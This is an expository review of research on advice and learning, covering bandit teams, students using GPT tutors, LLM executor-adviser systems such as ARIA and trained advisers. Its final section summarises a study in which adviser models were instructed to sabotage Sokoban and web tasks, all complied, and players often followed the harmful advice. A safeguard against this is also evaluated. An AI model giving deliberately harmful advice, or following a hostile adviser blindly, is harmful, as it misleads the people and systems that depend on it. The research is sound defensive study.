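$$\bar\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar\mu_i$ is the machine's average payout so far and $n_i$ is how often someone has played it. The second term is a bonus for machines with few pulls. Horizon-aware UCB, or HA-UCB, multiplies this bonus by a number that falls steadily from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last, because late exploration leaves little time to use what it finds.

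Suppose that on pull 12 one machine has averaged 2.5 over four pulls and another returned 1.5 on its only pull. UCB scores them 3.61 and 3.73, so it suggests the second. By then HA-UCB has reduced the bonus to 62 percent of UCB's, so it scores them 3.19 and 2.88 and suggests the first.

The other two algorithms pick the machine with the best average, except that 0.1-Greedy chooses at random 10 percent of the time and 0.9-Greedy does so 90 percent of the time. People playing alone had an average regret of 23.

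| Algorithm | Regret alone | Regret of its team with a person | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-UCB | 22 | 6 lower than the UCB team | 4.8 |
| UCB | 23 | – | 4.2 |
| 0.1-Greedy | 36 | 2 lower than the UCB team | 4.2 |
| 0.9-Greedy | 40 | Significantly higher than the HA-UCB and 0.1-Greedy teams | 2.5 |

People improved only when they played with HA-UCB, and that team also did better than HA-UCB alone. UCB is only one point worse than HA-UCB by itself, but its teams were six points worse than HA-UCB's. 0.1-Greedy is 13 points worse than UCB by itself but was as good a partner as UCB (its teams were two points better, but the difference was not significant).

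The evidence that a team can beat both its members is weaker than the evidence that teams differ from one another. The statistical test on regret appears to compare the four assisted conditions with one another, and Pandya and colleagues report no separate test of the HA-UCB team against people playing alone.

They also say that people gave higher trust ratings to algorithms that played better by themselves. But UCB and 0.1-Greedy got the same trust rating and the same average rank even though their solo scores differed by 13 points, so the ratings fit the team results at least as well as the solo results.

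### Suggestions that people refuse and then use

People changed their choice to the suggested one only about 4 percent of the time, or roughly once per game, whichever algorithm was advising them. The differences between teams are therefore unlikely to be explained by people switching to better machines when they saw a good suggestion.

Pandya and colleagues then measured how many pulls it took before people played a machine that the algorithm had suggested. For comparison, they worked out what each algorithm would have suggested in the games people had played alone. People playing alone took 5.4 pulls on average to play HA-UCB's choice, but fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. For 0.1-Greedy, the delay was about 2.5 pulls whether or not they saw the suggestions. Pandya and colleagues conclude that suggestions work implicitly, by changing a person's later strategy rather than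 the present choice.

The design supports the first half of this. Because people named a machine before seeing each new suggestion, a better first choice can only come from something they remembered. A bandit has no world gain, so the improvement is a memory gain. It is less clear what they remembered. They may have learned a better way of exploring, as the paper proposes. But someone who dislikes going back on a choice they have just announced might play the highlighted machine on the next turn instead, which would also produce few switches and a short delay. Or people who had lost track of six averages may have used the highlighting as a memory aid.

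Stopping the suggestions halfway through a game would help separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't do this. A person with a better strategy would keep playing well, while one who had been following the last highlighted machine would no longer have a highlight to follow. Since the order of games varied, the researchers could have checked whether people played better alone after assisted games than before them. They don't report this, and practice would make the comparison harder to interpret.

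They argue that some partners work better than others because people do best with an algorithm that explores as they do. They sorted the participants by hand into 21 who explored early and then settled on one or two machines, much as HA-UCB does, and 31 who kept exploring at the same rate. In the first group, 57 percent had their best assisted game with HA-UCB and 7 percent with 0.1-Greedy. In the second group, 16 percent had their best game with HA-UCB and 39 percent with 0.1-Greedy.

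I would not put much weight on the second group. Its average regret was about the same with either algorithm because the people who did better with HA-UCB had a larger margin. Each person's best game also depends partly on luck over 30 pulls. The first group is more convincing, with a regret of 16 when HA-UCB advised it, though nobody assigned people to strategies at random. Chan and colleagues showed theoretically that a better learner is not always easier to assist. That is a reason to expect the match between partners to matter, but not to expect similar partners to match best.

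### Why one measurement is not enough

Torrey and Taylor tested their students with the teacher switched off, because a score earned with help includes points gained just by obeying the teacher. Experiments with people need a test without help for the same reason. They also need a comparison group that practises without help, since help may replace practice that would have taught more.

The kind of help that improves performance more while people have it can produce a smaller gain afterwards. In an experiment with 251 people, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) compared an AI recommendation accompanied by an explanation with explanatory feedback that contained no recommendation. The recommendation produced the larger improvement while people had it (0.341 against 0.158 on a normalised scale), but the feedback produced the larger gain on the test afterwards (0.325 against 0.206).

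The second test should also use new problems. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that adults kept some of their gains when they answered questions without AI about a task they had just finished with it. The paper calls this "carry over" rather than "learning" because nobody was given a new task that required the same skills.

### Mathematics with an assistant, and then without

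Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, took both measurements in a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

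The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary GPT-4 chat window that would give the answer to anyone who asked. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but was told to give hints and hold back the full solution. It also had the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes.

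The scores below run from 0 to 1. They are the average score of the group without AI plus the effects estimated in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

With GPT Base, practice scores rose by 48 percent, but exam scores fell by 17 percent. Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that it improved learning.

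I think GPT Tutor is the more instructive case. Its messages were hints, which most people would call teaching, and they more than doubled the practice score. Yet its pupils did no better on the exam than those who had practised with a textbook. Given the margin of error, the effect on the exam score could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.02. So relative to ordinary practice, nearly all of the measured benefit came from directing. Pupils in both GPT groups misjudged how they had done. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

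### Answers or errors?

GPT Base was also right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It might have harmed pupils by teaching them mistakes rather than by doing the work for them.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether GPT Base's errors had misled the pupils by looking at individual problems. If the errors had misled them, GPT Base should have done the most damage on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for logical errors. During practice, arithmetic errors lowered pupils' scores about as much as logical errors did, although pupils should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. This suggests that the pupils were copying. The most common message to GPT Base was simply a request for the answer.

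That is decent evidence, but the two assistants differed in two ways, since GPT Tutor gave hints and also had the correct solutions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that an accurate assistant can also reduce later performance. Online participants worked on fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had every solution. In the second and better controlled experiment, which analyzed 585 people, everyone did the final problems without the assistant. Those who had used it earlier solved 71 percent of these problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 77 percent.

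Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. They chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups, although the groups scored about the same on a short pretest.

Liu and colleagues' results also make the second measurement harder to interpret. The researchers removed the assistant without warning and didn't tie pay to correct answers. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for the others. People may skip a problem because they can't solve it or because they are fed up, so a low score straight after the help stops can overstate how much knowledge is missing.

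### A study that points the other way

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot helped people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the laboratories allowed AI and half forbade it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, but the difference was not quite statistically significant ($p=0.068$).

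Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because more of the AI group admitted breaking the test's rules. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller effect is more reliable.

This result probably differs from the Turkish one because the help replaced different activities. A pupil who copies a solution skips the activity that the exam tests, while a student who lets a chatbot draft some paragraphs has more time to read, and this test covered facts and concepts. The AI group did spend less of its time writing and more of it reading and searching. In this experiment too, the few students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays with it, but their advantage was gone a week later.

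In ordinary coursework, the effect may be closer to zero. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, randomly gave some of 153 students on a university proof course earlier access to a chatbot and a tool that comments on finished attempts. Homework scores were 2.56 points higher with access, but scores on the next exam, taken without AI, did not differ significantly. The chatbot was instructed not to give complete steps, though students who kept asking could get them.

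Contractor and Reyes count six experiments that randomly steered learners towards one way of using the same tool. Steering them towards tutoring, explanation or note-taking raised later test scores in four, including the Turkish one, where the gap between the two assistants was 0.18 standard deviations. This seems to me reasonable evidence that hints teach more than answers, but much weaker evidence that hints teach more than working alone.

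### Whose reward?

None of these experiments is quite a shared-reward problem. In the Turkish school, practice and exam both counted towards pupils' grades. GPT Base raised the practice score by 0.137 and lowered the exam score by 0.054, so a pupil who cared only about grades would do better with it unless the exam counted more than about two and a half times as much as the practice. A pupil who mainly wanted to finish had even less reason to struggle. Copying may have been sensible given the pupils' goals, which differed from what their teachers wanted from the session.

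Neither score was part of GPT-4's objective. It followed its instructions, and neither set of instructions made it responsible for exam results. The suggesting algorithms in the bandit have a similar gap. UCB suggests the machine it would play if it were playing alone, without accounting for a person who will probably refuse the suggestion but may remember it. Pandya and colleagues propose treating the problem as a cooperative game, in which the algorithm is rewarded only with what the person's own pulls earn and can influence those pulls only through what the person knows.

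Sharing the participants' reward would still not make the algorithm the kind of teacher a school wants. The participants had no use for what they knew about the machines after pull 30, so leaving them with more knowledge would not in itself have increased the algorithm's reward. The pupils, however, were supposed to retain what they learned after the session. An assistant that shared that goal would have to be rewarded for their exam results, much as the teachers that Kim and colleagues trained were rewarded based on practice after the advice had stopped.

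## Language models as advisers and as students

A language model usually keeps nothing from one task to the next, whereas a pupil who copies an answer may remember some of it. The model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, which change only in training. During a task, it also has a context, which is the text it has received and written so far. Advice enters the context and can influence everything the model does until the task ends. Unless someone then trains the model on that advice, it will need the same advice again for the next similar task.

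A designer who pairs two models can therefore choose which of them learns. In some systems from 2025 and 2026, neither model learns. In others, only the adviser learns, and in others a student trains on the adviser's explanations.

### Paying for a second opinion

Using the strongest model for every step of a long task is expensive. A cheaper model, the executor, can do the work and occasionally consult a stronger one, which reads the work so far and comments on it but never acts. Because language models are poor at finding their own errors, *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate controller, ARIA, to decide when to consult the stronger model, rather than leaving that decision to the executor.

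ARIA can call the adviser at three kinds of moment:

- before the executor receives its next instruction;
- when progress has stalled and the system is about to make a new plan;
- just before the executor submits its final answer.

At each decision point, ARIA either stays silent or consults the adviser, which it can do up to four times per task. When consulted, the adviser receives the task and the record of the work, and recommends what to do next. The system includes the recommendation in the executor's next instruction.

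ARIA bases its choice on very little. It knows which of four stages the task has reached, whether the work so far has produced an error message, clean output or no output, and whether it has already consulted the adviser. That makes $4\times3\times2=24$ possible situations. For each one, it keeps an estimate of the value of consulting and of staying silent. A task with $N$ consultations earns

$$G=Y-\kappa N,$$

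where $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The penalty $\kappa$ is the price of one consultation as a fraction of the cost of consulting at every opportunity, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the designer chooses. If that fraction is a quarter and $\lambda$ is 0.1, then $\kappa$ is 0.025. Leaving aside its effect on later consultations, advice is then worth buying if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points.

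During training, ARIA tries both choices and averages the results that follow each. Sowietzki and colleagues trained it separately for three benchmarks, which cover repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and serving a telephone company's customers (τ²-bench). For each benchmark, they used 20 to 50 tasks for training and 40 or 50 new ones for testing. Gemini 3 Flash was the executor and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the adviser. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the cost of the whole test, averaged over three runs.

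| When the adviser helps | Software repair | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| When the system's own language model asks | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| At random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| At every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
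| At the start, at the end and when progress stalls | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| When ARIA chooses | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Stronger model does all the work | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

In software repair, ARIA closed 68 percent of the gap between the two models at less than half the cost of using the stronger one throughout. Deciding during the task mattered, since a method that picked one model before each task began solved only 30.0 percent of the tasks, for $25.03.

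The timing of advice explains much of the difference. On the software tasks, random consultation used nearly as much advice as ARIA (2.53 consultations per task against 2.78), but its success rate was 20 points lower. When the system's own language model had to request advice itself, it did so only 0.41 times per task, and usually late. The evidence that timing matters is weaker for command-line work, where ARIA solved no more tasks than the fixed rule, though ARIA cost 9 percent less.

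With a budget of ten consultations instead of four, consulting at every opportunity solved 54.7 percent of the software tasks for about $28, a higher success rate than ARIA's but at a higher cost. In customer service, the larger budget lowered the success rate.

The best times to consult an adviser also depend on the task. More than half of ARIA's consultations in software tasks came just before the final answer, while 82 percent in customer service came after the third opportunity but before the final answer. A controller trained on one kind of task may therefore work poorly on another. Sowietzki and colleagues tested only one pair of models in one software framework.

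### Good advice that nobody uses

ARIA decides when the executor gets advice, but it can't make the executor follow it. To measure the timing of advice separately from whether the executor followed it, Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model identify the main cause of each failure, and checked a sample of its judgements against human ones. On software tasks, the main cause was that the executor ignored the advice in 58 percent of failures with ARIA, compared with 16 percent with random consultation. The human check confirmed that in the ARIA cases, relevant advice had reached the executor.

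Over three runs of 50 tasks, this comes to about 45 of ARIA's 78 failures, compared with about 17 of 108. Better timing prevented many other failures, especially those where the system hadn't checked its work properly, but left more cases of ignored advice. Following the advice wouldn't have rescued all 45 tasks, because the pair would then have solved 78 percent of the tasks, well above the 62 percent that the stronger model solved alone.

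The doctor who follows only some recommendations presents a similar problem. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adviser responds by changing what it recommends, whereas ARIA can change only when the adviser speaks. ARIA still accounts for ignored advice indirectly, because it learns from the final result. If the executor never acted on advice at some stage, consulting there would only reduce the reward by $\kappa$, and ARIA would learn not to do it. Just before the final answer to a software task, the executor ignored the advice 36 to 40 percent of the time. ARIA still often consulted there, presumably because the advice that the executor did use improved the result enough to outweigh $\kappa$.

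Advice stays in the context for the rest of the task, so one consultation can improve several later steps, much as a reminder helps a forgetful agent in a maze. The executor has no memory gain across tasks. Only ARIA's table of values improves from one training task to the next, and it contains nothing about how to repair software.

### Training the adviser and leaving the worker alone

Companies often sell access to their strongest models without letting customers change the weights. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, work around this by training a small model to write advice for a larger one whose weights stay fixed. They call the larger model the student, although only the small model is trained.

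1. The adviser reads a problem and writes several different pieces of advice.
2. The fixed model answers the problem with each piece of advice in its context.
3. A program scores the answers.
4. The adviser's weights change so that advice with above-average scores becomes more likely and the rest becomes less likely.

Suppose the adviser writes eight pieces of advice. Two lead to a correct answer and score 1, and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training reinforces the two successful pieces, which score 0.75 above the average, and discourages the other six, which score 0.25 below it. Training uses no expert-written examples of advice and needs no access to the fixed model's weights.

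In one experiment, the knowledge clearly ended up in the adviser rather than in the model it advised. The system had to write reviews for five named users, each of whom wanted a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, that the prompt didn't mention. A review scored 1 if it was exactly the right length and less the further it was from that length. At first the adviser made up preferences for the users, but by the end of training the average score was 0.94. The fixed model, GPT-4o mini, could write a review of the right length for each user only because the adviser told it the length every time.

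In the other tasks, an untrained adviser was useless or harmful. Asawa and colleagues tested translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, where a human expert scores 51.6 on a measure of similarity to the correct translation. They also tested calculating income tax and repairing software in as few steps as possible.

| Fixed model and task | Alone | With untrained adviser | With trained adviser |
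|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, translation score | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, tax returns correct | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, software tasks solved | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, average steps | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

For the tax returns, the fixed model first made an attempt, and the adviser then commented on it. Bad comments evidently turned some correct attempts into wrong ones. In software repair, the untrained adviser made the work faster but less successful. Training the adviser restored the success rate and kept most of the speed gain.

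The trained advisers also helped stronger models they had not been trained with. GPT-5.2's score on the tax returns rose from 67.2 to 85.6 percent, although the test had only 25 problems. Gemini 3 Pro needed 26.3 steps instead of 31.7, or 17 percent fewer. (The paper's abstract gives 24.6 percent for this model, but that figure matches the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) GPT-5's translation score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8, because GPT-5 already had much of the knowledge the adviser had learned. In ordinary competition mathematics, a small adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results, probably because its advice added nothing useful.

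This setup delegates nearly all the learning to the adviser. The adviser explores by trying different wordings and stores what it learns from the rewards in its weights, while the fixed model contributes only the skills it already had. Without the adviser, GPT-4o mini's translation score would return to 33.1, no matter how many sentences it had translated with help.

Omidshafiei and colleagues warned against using task reward as an adviser's reward, but their warning doesn't apply to Asawa and colleagues' adviser. The model it advises is fixed, will never work alone, and has no lasting memory for the adviser to improve.

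If the worker's weights are available, training it may be better than advising it. In one comparison on Kalamang, advice from a small Qwen model raised a larger one's score from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the larger model directly raised its score to 42.4 and removed the need for an adviser. But direct training can damage a model's other skills, while an adviser leaves them intact and can be switched off.

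### Explanations that become training material

In 2025, researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI used reinforcement learning to train models as teachers. Each teacher receives a problem and its correct solution, and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other. Its reward depends on the probability a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. The reward falls if a student model that has seen only the problem assigns low probability to the steps of the explanation.

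The second part is necessary because a teacher rewarded only for the student's confidence would learn to announce answers. Suppose a student gives the correct solution a probability of 0.6 after reading a careful argument and 0.95 after reading a text that only announces the answer. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51 and −0.05, so the announcement would get the higher reward on confidence alone. But a student that doesn't yet know the answer has no reason to expect the announcement. If the announcement's penalty for implausibility exceeds the argument's by more than 0.46, the argument gets the higher total reward.

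The student then trains on the finished explanations, which changes its weights, and the researchers test it without the teacher. They report that explanations from a teacher with 7 billion weights produced better students than the reasoning of much larger models.

Here the student does learn, but the teacher's reward doesn't measure that learning directly. The program calculates the reward while the explanation is in the student's context and the student's weights are fixed, whereas Kim and colleagues waited until the advice had stopped. The difference could matter, as it did for the Turkish pupils who practised with hints. The reward therefore only predicts how well an explanation will teach, and testing the trained student shows whether the prediction was right.

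### Whose reward is it?

A model with frozen weights receives no reward, so it is not an agent in the sense of the multi-agent MDP. Its behavior comes from its earlier training and its present instructions, and would not change if the designer counted failures as successes.

ARIA is the only part of its system that learns from $G$. For ARIA, the executor and the adviser are part of the environment, so it faces a single-agent decision problem. The same is true of the adviser that Asawa and colleagues trained.

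These systems also violate the MMDP's assumption that every agent sees the full state. Two tasks can look identical to ARIA even though one needs a single hint and the other is hopeless. The executor is also not penalised for using advice, so if it could ask freely, it would not limit its requests unless it was instructed or trained to.

The designer therefore establishes the shared goal through prompts and training. The executor can't inspect its adviser's prompt, so it has to assume that the adviser has the same goal.

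### An adviser with other instructions

Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. One language model played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, while another advised it. The boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push may be impossible to undo. The researchers instructed the adviser either to help the player or to make it fail, and the adviser had the correct solution in both cases. The player knew only that the advice might or might not be useful.

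Five models took turns as adviser and student on ten puzzles. Students solved an average of 72 percent of the puzzles unassisted, 88 percent with a helpful adviser, and 37 percent with a harmful one.

These figures measure how often players followed the advice only indirectly, since a player can follow good advice and still fail. A closer measure counts only the puzzles where advice could change the result. Averaged over the five advisers, helpful advice turned 76 percent of failures into successes, and harmful advice turned 58 percent of successes into failures.

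Skill at the task gave little protection against harmful advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both solved nearly every puzzle alone, but their scores for resisting harmful advice imply that, with a harmful adviser, GPT-5 still solved 44 of 50 puzzles and Grok 4 Fast only 12. When the researchers warned the players that the adviser might be trying to mislead them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as they had alone, but Grok 4 Fast still did much worse.

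Players generally wrote less reasoning when the advice was good, which is sensible if a teammate has already done the thinking. But they also wrote less on puzzles they could have solved alone but failed under harmful advice. Players who trust an adviser can skip reasoning that might have shown them the advice was wrong.

Every adviser model would give harmful advice when prompted to, though Claude Sonnet 4 often recommended the correct plan anyway.

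In later experiments, Robinson and colleagues tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on more practical tasks. The models had to find a safe web page, choose something to buy and decide which of several changes to accept into a program. They succeeded 71 percent of the time without advice, 91 percent with helpful advice and 31 percent with harmful advice.

The models had some ability to recognise bad choices. When asked to estimate how good the possible results were, they rated the harmful adviser's choice at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54. The researchers therefore built a safeguard that uses the model's own estimates when it receives advice, and compared this safeguard with a plain warning.

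| Protection | Success with helpful advice | Success with harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 30.6% |
| Warning | 75.5% | 48.7% |
| Safeguard | 73.9% | 66.9% |

The safeguard undoes most of the harm but also removes most of the benefit. A model that ignored all advice would succeed 71.2 percent of the time, and a protected model with a helpful adviser does less than 3 percentage points better.

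Whether protection is worthwhile depends on the probability $q$ that the adviser is helpful. The expected success rate is $0.911q+0.306(1-q)$ without protection and $0.739q+0.669(1-q)$ with the safeguard. If these averages are accurate, the safeguard is the best choice only when $q$ is between about 0.61 and 0.68. The model should trust the adviser above that range and work alone below it. The warning is never the best choice. A safeguard that kept more of the benefit of good advice would be useful over a wider range, but with this one it is usually better to find out who wrote the adviser's instructions.
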